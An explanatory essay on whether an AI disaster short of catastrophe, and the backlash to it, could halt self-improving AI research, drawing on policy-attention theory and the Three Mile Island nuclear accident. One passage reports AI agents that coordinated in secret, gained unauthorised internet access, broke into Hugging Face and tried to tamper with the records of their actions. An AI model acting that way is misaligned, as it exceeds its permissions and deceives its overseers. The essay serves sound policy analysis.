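# Could an AI disaster short of catastrophe, and the public backlash to it, halt AI development?

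## What would a backlash have to stop, and for how long?

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Since the 1960s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that this process could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and large rise in AI ability that would leave human ability far behind. The idea has many critics. Some think AI systems would run out of easy improvements. Others expect that well before AI can improve itself without human help, an AI system will cause a bad accident, help someone commit an atrocity, or plainly slip out of its operators' control, and a frightened public will demand that the work stop.

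Whether a backlash would halt AI development depends on politics and on which work it would have to stop. A public can be furious about AI, and even win new laws, without affecting the research that would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### How research could feed on itself

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine than any person could, and that machine could do the same. Researchers now usually call this "recursive self-improvement". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the research with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it, and in that broad sense it has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*,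 cite figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, showing that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and that by August the figure had reached 26%. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and guesses at its length run from weeks to decades.

Chan and colleagues give a worked example of the feedback. Suppose AI systems already do all the research on AI software. At today's pace, better software halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months. Each such doubling of efficiency also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. On the historical figures they use, the gain in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes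 about 76% as long as the one before: 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, down to about two weeks for the ninth. The nine doublings take 17 months, compared with about 40 at a steady pace, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The result depends entirely on the 76% figure. If each doubling took longer than the last, the same loop would fizzle out, and we can't yet rule that out. The underlying estimates come from three subfields of AI research, and for two of them the plausible range includes values at which this would happen. The example also ignores any shortage of chips or data. Ord adds that even if the ideas keep coming, designing and training a new model takes some time, so the speed-up must ease once that cycle can get no shorter.

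The loop does not seem to sustain itself yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since early 2025. That estimate relies on engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high, but they also believe the true figure is rising. A backlash now would still come before the loop sustains itself, though perhaps not long before.

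### Where a backlash fits in Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into three premises, so that a doubter has to say which one fails. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

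Chalmers supports the first claim by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ relies on the fact that once a method such as machine learning works, engineers can usually improve it. The step to AI++ follows Good's reasoning and requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, and that to 2.5%, the gains would shrink toward zero.

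Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers reasons that anyone who has a capacity will use it, given the will and reasonably favourable circumstances. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a lack of energy or a nuclear war that wrecks the world's industry. Motivational defeaters occur when people lose interest in building such machines, or actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters.

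A backlash is partly a motivational defeater and partly a situational one. *The Singularity: A Reply*, by Chalmers, lists catastrophes as situational defeaters, and a catastrophe works by destroying the means to continue. The much smaller disasters considered here would leave the chips, code and researchers in place, so research would stop only if people decided to stop it. That makes the backlash motivational in Chalmers's classification. For a developer that still wants to continue, however, a ban is an outside circumstance, and in that sense a situational defeater. The distinction matters for how long a halt can last, because a ban holds only while enough people with power want it, whereas a wrecked industry has to be rebuilt before development can resume.

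### Disasters that leave society standing

A sub-catastrophic disaster is an AI accident, misuse event or act of misbehaviour that does real or visible harm but leaves humans in control and society working. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a city blackout caused by power grid software misjudging demand. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system's help, as when a gang has a chatbot write the code that locks up a hospital's records.

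Visible misbehaviour is conduct by an AI system that its operators neither asked for nor wanted, and it can alarm people even when it does little damage. In a 2026 example recounted by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work on hacking tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

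The kind of disaster affects whom people blame. They may blame the firm that ran the software after an accident, the criminal after misuse, and the technology itself after misbehaviour by the AI. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether any such "warning shot" would lead to a halt in development.

### What a halt would have to cover

A product-level halt takes one model out of use while work on the next continues. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal of this type, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu in July, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A technology-level halt stops a whole line of research. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI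 until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

The loop is hard to target because nobody has defined its boundaries. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is wary of new regulation in general, but its supporters face the same difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a formal model of the loop, starts from the observation that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Ord mentions milder options than a ban, including a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels of ability, but those need a measure too.

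A rule that kept a dangerous chatbot off the market could leave its maker free to use the same model to develop a successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as a developer's use of its own system exclusively inside the company. It often begins months before public release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for half a year before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release, since the models that write code and run experiments for the company determine what it can sell later.

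Laws drafted before the 2026 incidents vary in how well they cover AI systems used inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no means of enforcement against a system that never leaves the company. California's and New York's statutes do mention internal use, but they leave key words such as "extensively" undefined and mainly require summaries and incident reports. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question. Charlotte Stix and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that it can reasonably be read that way, because it applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use". Pistillo also sees good arguments for that reading, but points out that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service.

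### Seven links and three tests

For a disaster to end in a halt to self-improvement, a whole chain has to hold:

1. An AI system causes, or plays a part in, a harmful or alarming event.
2. People blame AI for it.
3. Enough of them demand action that politicians respond.
4. A government adopts a binding rule.
5. The rule covers the research that improves AI.
6. The rule takes effect in time.
7. The rule lasts.

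A chain this long is weaker than it looks. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about one time in five. The links are not independent, though, since a sufficiently shocking event would strengthen most of them at once. Development could also halt without every link holding. Companies might stop voluntarily, or public opposition might deprive AI research of the data centres it needs, without any rule against the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

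The links fall under three tests. One is reach, meaning whether a restriction affects the research that makes AI better. It covers the links from blame to coverage, because what people blame and demand shapes what the rule forbids. If they blame one company's product, the rule will probably be about products.

For a backlash to work in time, the disaster has to happen early enough, and the policy lag, the time from the disaster to a binding restriction in force, has to be short enough. In the 17-month example above, a law that took two years to pass and enter into force would arrive after the pace of progress had already risen tenfold, even if the disaster happened on the first day. Ord raises a worse possibility, that large jumps in ability from one model to the next would remove any chance to learn from the harm that middling systems do. In that case, a disaster short of catastrophe that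 could prompt a backlash might never happen.

The last link in the argument is how long a halt would hold. A moratorium, or temporary stop, may expire or lose its supporters. Rules that permit an activity under conditions such as testing or licensing may survive far longer, but they let the work continue.

### Delaying an explosion and preventing one

A restriction that passes the tests of reach and speed may still only postpone an intelligence explosion. To prevent one, it has to last as long as anyone is able to cause one. The American proposals of 2026 differ in how long they would last. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes California bills that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Khanna's ban would end when safeguards exist. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's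 bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently.

Chalmers's conclusion would survive a twenty-year ban, because by "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He allowed that governments might block the path to AI, but doubted that they could do so "indefinitely". A shorter delay could still be valuable. Chan and colleagues stress that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, and would come too late if work on them began only once the dangerous systems existed. A ten-year halt would give people time to build those safeguards, but it would lend little support to the prediction that an intelligence explosion will never happen.

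A rule in one country binds only developers there, which limits either aim. Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. How long a halt in one country delays the frontier depends on who is ahead. If the leading developers all work under the rule and their nearest rival abroad is a year behind, the halt delays the frontier by that year, plus whatever time the rival loses by no longer having a leader to copy. If the rival is level, the halt delays the frontier hardly at all. For a longer delay, governments would have to agree on a common halt, and Chan and colleagues urge them to prepare ways of checking that everyone complies.

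## Why does alarm after a disaster rise and then fade?

How long a ban on AI research lasted would depend partly on how long the public stayed frightened. The economist Anthony Downs thought public alarm usually faded quickly. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he asked whether Americans' sudden enthusiasm for the environment would last, and answered by describing a general pattern in public interest, the issue-attention cycle. He argued that public alarm about a domestic problem is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. Alarm rises and falls in a fairly regular sequence, which depends on the nature of the problem and on how the news media deal with the public. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the main part of the essay.

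### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts may already be worried, but most people haven't noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than by the time the public took an interest. In the next stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes people aware of the problem. They also come to believe that society can fix it fairly quickly if it tries, which Downs called "euphoric enthusiasm". He attributed this partly to American politics, in which the public presses leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.

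In the third stage, people gradually realize that solving the problem would take money and also sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements that cause it often benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but people keep buying them to get around. The fourth stage follows almost imperceptibly, as some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then, the public has usually discovered a newer issue and become alarmed about it.

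The cycle ends in a post-problem stage, where interest revives only occasionally. But the agencies and programmes that politicians created when interest peaked almost always survive and often continue to have some effect.

### Would alarm about AI follow the cycle?

Downs thought that only some problems follow this pattern, and that those generally share three features to some degree. AI has some of these features more than others.

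One reason alarm fades is that most people do not suffer from the problem themselves. Downs had in mind ills such as poverty and unemployment, which usually touched fewer than 15% of Americans. A sub-catastrophic AI disaster would nearly always leave most people unharmed too. A blackout might hit one city, or a ransomware attack one chain of hospitals. Everyone else would learn of it from the news and then have nothing to remind them. Harm that reached most households, such as broad job losses, would hold public attention longer. Thingfinder points out that in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, economic conditions are a perennial worry while most other issues come and go. But people angry about job losses would probably ask for laws to protect jobs, which need not affect AI research at all.

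Another feature is that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority, or a powerful minority. AI partly fits this. If a government withdrew a popular chatbot, its users would feel the loss the same day. If it stopped research on better models but left existing ones running, ordinary users would lose only improvements they had never seen. So voters might take longer to tire of a halt to research than of a ban on a product. But developers and their investors would feel the cost immediately, and they would probably spend heavily to tell the public about lost jobs, lost investment and ground lost to foreign rivals.

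The last of Downs's features is that the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them. Public interest in the causes of the riots fell sharply once the riots left the nightly news. AI fits this feature least well, since new models keep arriving, and if they cause more frequent and serious incidents, each one could set off the alarm again. Poverty in the 1960s did not renew public alarm in this way. But Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suggests that harmful events may stop drawing special attention if they become frequent. The work that a halt would have to cover, engineers and AI agents running experiments inside a company, also gives television very little to show.

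### Why some disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has long studied the moment of alarmed discovery. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until they have watched its effects, and he usually allows two years for that.

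In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For each event he gathered data on its size (such as deaths and property damage) and its scope (how many people it might reasonably affect). He then measured how much the agenda grew afterwards, and looked at who testified before congressional committees and what they talked about.

Oil spills were Birkland's clearest case of change. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. Environmental groups testified far more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and spoke of spills in general. Pictures of oiled birds in a pristine wilderness helped the environmental groups. Birkland doubts that the spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier,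 before broadcasters could send out such pictures live.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. It did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and both sides of the nuclear debate already held firm positions. The nuclear industry was much more willing to talk to Congress about its accident than the oil industry was about the *Exxon Valdez*, because it could present the accident as a success for its back-up safety systems. An AI developer could make the same argument after an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed people but caused no visible physical damage.

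A disaster's visible damage does not lead to prevention unless an organised group uses it to press for change. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) found that hurricanes and earthquakes did little for mitigation, the work of making the next disaster less destructive. The people who press for mitigation are mostly engineers, scientists and emergency planners, with no popular movement behind them. Residents and local officials want relief and rebuilding, and they tend to lose interest in mitigation once rebuilding is under way, although that is the best time for it. From 1988 to mid-1996, the US federal government spent less than 2% as much through its main grant programme for mitigation after disasters as it did on general disaster relief.

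Birkland no longer thinks that a disaster clarifies its own causes and so narrows the argument about what to do. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and a shortage of money for school programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, because it cannot easily regulate entertainment, does not run schools and faced a strong gun lobby. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had carried weapons past airport checkpoints and through cockpit doors that did not lock. The attacks nevertheless revived almost every idea that aviation security experts already had, and gave conservatives an occasion to pass criminal law changes that they had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, lawmakers would likewise hear many explanations and remedies, and a ban on self-improvement would compete with remedies that are easier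 to write and enforce.

### The policy window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why ideas already in circulation do well after a disaster. The book draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate streams, made up of problems, proposed solutions, and politics (the national mood, elections and who holds office). Policy can change when someone joins all three during a "policy window", a period when officials are paying attention, a workable solution is available and the politics are favourable. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as often fleeting, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

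A single event may not open a policy window. Kingdon interviewed transport experts over several years, and they mentioned air accidents only in 1979, soon after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. People can dismiss one accident as a fluke, but two close together look like a trend. A cluster of moderate AI incidents might therefore do more to open a window than a single larger one.

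According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a window for political change closes when the problem appears to have been dealt with, people decide the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Supporters of a halt to AI development have already done some of the preparation, since American legislators proposed several restrictions in 2026. But having rival proposals is also a weakness, and arguments over what counts as AI self-improvement would use up time while the window is open.

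Opponents of change have an easier task because, as Birkland explains, they can delay until the pressure to "do something" eases and the public begins to weigh the downsides of change. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, does this after school shootings by saying it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste. AI companies could argue against haste more plausibly than most industries, because AI is hard to understand.

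### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Even if Downs and Kingdon are right that attention is brief, a backlash may still achieve a lot. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied eight American issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They counted magazine and newspaper articles, congressional activity and interest groups, and followed regulation and share prices. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describes long periods of slow, cautious change with short bursts of rapid change between them, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium.

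Policy usually changes little because officials cannot consider every issue at once and so ignore most of them, as the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* explains. When the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, the industry and friendly officials also build institutions that protect it, and these can last for decades. The protection collapses when the public comes to see the technology differently and other parts of government claim authority over it. In 1955 Americans believed that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it dangerous. In this account, a brief surge of alarm can set policy for decades if it changes which institutions are in charge. Whether an AI disaster would change them matters more than how long it stayed in the headlines.

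Public spending shows a similar pattern. *A general empirical law of public budgets* examined budgets in many Western democracies and found that yearly changes follow a power function, meaning that most are tiny but very large ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The exact shape is open to doubt. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 article, co-written by Jones, that warned researchers against inferring a power law from log-log plots. The pattern of many small changes and a few big jumps does not depend on that formula.

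Attention changes more easily than law does. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) examined several decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. It found that in all three countries institutional friction, the resistance that rules and procedures offer to change, grew at later stages of the policy process. Editors can change a front page overnight, while a bill has to pass through committees and votes. An AI disaster would therefore lead to blame and public demands more easily than to a binding rule that halts development.

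### What remains when attention goes

The strongest objection to treating fading attention as fatal comes from Downs's own account, in which the programmes and agencies created during the alarm remain after the public loses interest. This depends on the government acting before people realise the cost, and Downs left vague which comes first.

Downs relied on his impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in records. Peters and Hogwood listed all 2,071 changes they could find in the organisation of the US federal government from March 1933 to July 1982, and classed each as the creation, replacement or abolition of an organisation. They also used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

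Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which held between 29% and 67% of all its government reorganisations. For seven of the twelve areas that the polls covered, this peak fell in the same decade as the peak of public concern, and for four it came in the decade after. The environment, Downs's own example, was one of those four. Peters and Hogwood grouped their data by decade, so their figures cannot show whether a surge lasted six months or six years. That is a serious gap for AI, because a takeoff might happen within a single decade.

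On the survival of institutions, they reported that in five areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This figure overstates the support for the objection. Their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. The five areas also exclude housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, but include education, where by their own count activity was highest in the final period, so there is no later period to compare. Converting their counts into changes per year gives a more mixed result.

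| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Defence shows the largest rise, but the Korean War and the Cold War kept it busy, so the rise is weak evidence about the lasting effects of an old alarm. The method also misses the simplest kind of persistence, because an agency that continues unchanged adds nothing to the count. The data therefore support Downs only modestly on this point.

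Surviving institutions also change. In the commerce category, which includes labour, replacements made up 38% of organisational changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s, as officials rebuilt what the New Deal had set up. An AI agency created in response to a disaster might outlast the alarm, but its successors might relax its most important rule.

Some programmes do not survive. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for natural disasters. Its supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle when an earthquake struck in 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that same year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland argues that it was easy to end because one agency head had started it without a mandate from Congress and few local supporters fought for it. An AI restriction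 that depended on a president's order would be vulnerable because it too would lack a mandate from Congress.

Even a statutory moratorium would lack some of the defences that Peters and Hogwood describe. An established agency has staff who want to keep their jobs and clients who want to keep their benefits, and both resist its abolition. A moratorium without an agency to run it would have neither, and the companies under it would have strong reason to campaign to end it.

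## Did Three Mile Island stop nuclear power?

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 probably did not stop nuclear power in the United States. It was the worst accident in the history of the American nuclear industry, though it physically hurt almost nobody. American utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978 and none in the next 25 years, but orders had nearly stopped by 1975. The country also had many more reactors in 1990 than when the accident happened. Nuclear power is still the best-known example of a technology that a frightened public is supposed to have stopped, and some people expect an AI disaster to have the same effect on AI.

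### The accident

On 28 March 1979, a mechanical failure and operators' mistakes starved one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, of cooling water, and its core overheated and partly melted. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, the small releases of radioactive material had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The accident's main harm to health was mental distress, mostly short-lived, among some of the plant's neighbours and workers.

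The accident frightened the public more because *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about trouble at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier.

### Orders had already collapsed

American utilities adopted nuclear power quickly. A New Jersey company ordered the first commercial-scale plant in 1963 (Ebinger 2016, *Three Strikes and Out?*), and General Electric and Westinghouse soon offered reactors at fixed prices that could compete with coal in much of the country. Orders reached 29 in 1967, dipped, and peaked at 42 in 1973. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, the official American count.

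| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
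| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 96 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

From 1975 to 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. This is the main evidence Hultman and Koomey (2013) give in *Three Mile Island* against blaming the accident for the industry's decline. They point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

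The problems were mostly economic. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, a longer, earlier version of the argument, explains them. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, and utilities planned their plants as if that would continue. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut growth to around 3%. Utilities aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand. They had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more in 1975, and the margin stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. With that much spare capacity, they had little reason to start plants that would take at least five years to build.

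Interest rates matter a great deal for a project that earns nothing until it is finished, and they peaked at about 20% around the time of the accident. Builders had also started work on many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law created competitive power markets, in which investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers.

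According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. They cited their finances and lower forecasts of demand.

The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accident might explain many of the 60% of cancellations that came after it. Utilities cancelled 48 orders from 1979 to 1982, compared with 37 in the previous four years, though record interest rates and the glut of power stations would have increased cancellations anyway. The collapse in orders is much stronger evidence that the decline began before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the last order that led to a working reactor came more than five years before the accident.

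### What the accident did change

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for a time. It had granted four full-power licences in 1978, and its *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* lists none for 1979 and two for 1980. These are yearly totals, so they show only that the first new full-power licence came between nine and 21 months after the accident.

After that the agency resumed licensing, and it granted 51 full-power licences between 1980 and 1996. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%. Three Mile Island's other reactor, which the accident had not damaged, stayed shut until 1985 and then ran for another 34 years, according to Physics Today.

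Public opinion moved further than the regulator did. In the mid-1970s polls generally found more Americans in favour of building new plants than against, but support dropped after the accident, and by the mid-1980s opponents were a clear majority. Koomey thinks the accident made people think twice largely because the industry had assured them that it couldn't happen. Other embarrassments, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, had already damaged the industry's credibility. But orders for new plants had collapsed while most people with an opinion still favoured building them.

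The accident probably affected the industry most through new safety rules for plants still under construction. The NRC required changes in emergency planning, operator training, radiation protection and the design of equipment to suit its operators, and it tightened its supervision. New rules disrupt half-built plants most, because crews may have to redo finished work while engineers revise the drawings.

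Plant builders faced this kind of disruption well before 1979. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count of official guides to acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied them to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out completed work. A 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, affected 88 reactors. So even if regulation killed nuclear power in the United States, that wouldn't show that the accident was responsible, because regulation had already been growing for eight years.

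### How much did the accident add to the cost?

The best evidence that the accident mattered a great deal comes from construction costs. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. The study used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest paid during construction. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, describes the United States as an outlier, with much steeper cost increases than elsewhere.

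Their main American result, as Pielke reports it, is that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost leaves out interest, so high interest rates can't directly explain the difference in cost, which Pielke attributes to physical rework and redesign. Nordhaus goes further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, arguing that these delays and costs are why the United States stopped building nuclear plants.

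The timing of orders again counts against that conclusion, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors before costs rose sharply. The comparison also probably overstates the accident's effect. Projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so the later group contains disproportionately many plants that would have been slow and expensive anyway. Costs and build times also varied widely within that group. One of its reactors, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build and cost a fairly competitive $3,100 per kilowatt.

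Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, fiercely criticised the study, including its comparison with other countries. They think its French figures understate the real cost of France's reactors by €33 billion once interest is counted. In their reading, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in nearly every country studied, whether or not it had had an accident, and the exception, South Korea, relied on unaudited numbers from its own utility. The two sides disagree less about Three Mile Island than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs through new requirements, and add that longer construction also raised financing costs, which overnight costs exclude, but they object to making the accident the main cause.

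*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor design had stayed the same. A government cost database of the time listed many causes for this, including proliferating safety rules, rework, designs that kept changing to meet new requirements, and the low morale that resulted from all of these.

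They also measured how much steel and concrete a worker installed per hour. In American construction overall, the rate fell by about 14% over the period they studied. In nuclear construction it fell five to six times as fast, with a sudden drop between 1979 and 1980. That drop is the most direct sign of the accident's effect in any of the cost studies, though the rate may also have fallen because utilities were stretching out projects to save cash.

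Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to separate safety rules from other causes of rising costs for one component, the containment building, which is the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Direct interference from safety inspection and compliance accounted for about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017. That figure is a poor measure of Three Mile Island's effect. About 80% of the increase came after 1987, mainly from a new design with much thicker steel, and the study modelled only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant. Worker surveys from 1976–87 also found that missing tools and materials, which are hard to blame on the NRC, caused 27% of unproductive time.

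Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the strongest claim about the accident's effect. Starting from a US goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, they argue that the accident both halted the growth of the fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. But by the end of 1978, before the accident, utilities had ordered only 259 reactors and cancelled 53 of them, and almost no new orders were coming in. Measuring the accident's effect against 1,000 reactors therefore attributes to it a large shortfall that weak demand had already caused.

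The accident seems to have made an existing decline deeper and longer. Nobody knows by how much, because that depends on whether utilities would have returned to nuclear power in the 1990s if it had been cheaper and less frightening. Later American attempts suggest they would have struggled. The builders of two reactors in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and two in Georgia ended up costing about $35 billion against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Neither project followed a recent American accident. But the 30-year break in construction had made restarting harder, and the workforce's lost experience was one reason for the overruns in Georgia.

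### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Countries sometimes reacted very differently to the same nuclear accident. After Three Mile Island, France kept building a standard series of reactors, typically taking 65 to 90 months for each, and Japan and South Korea also kept building.

The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse than Three Mile Island, and its fallout reached much of Europe. In a 1987 referendum, Italians repealed laws that helped the state site and promote nuclear plants, and the government shut the last reactors by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Italians voted against it by more than nine to one. Neighboring France kept its reactors and finished building more.

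Italy had built only four nuclear plants and could replace their output with imports and other fuels, so giving up nuclear power was a modest inconvenience. France was coming to depend on its reactors, all run by a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, for most of its electricity. Giving them up would have meant rebuilding the country's power system. Italian law also let opponents put the question to a direct vote while the public was still alarmed.

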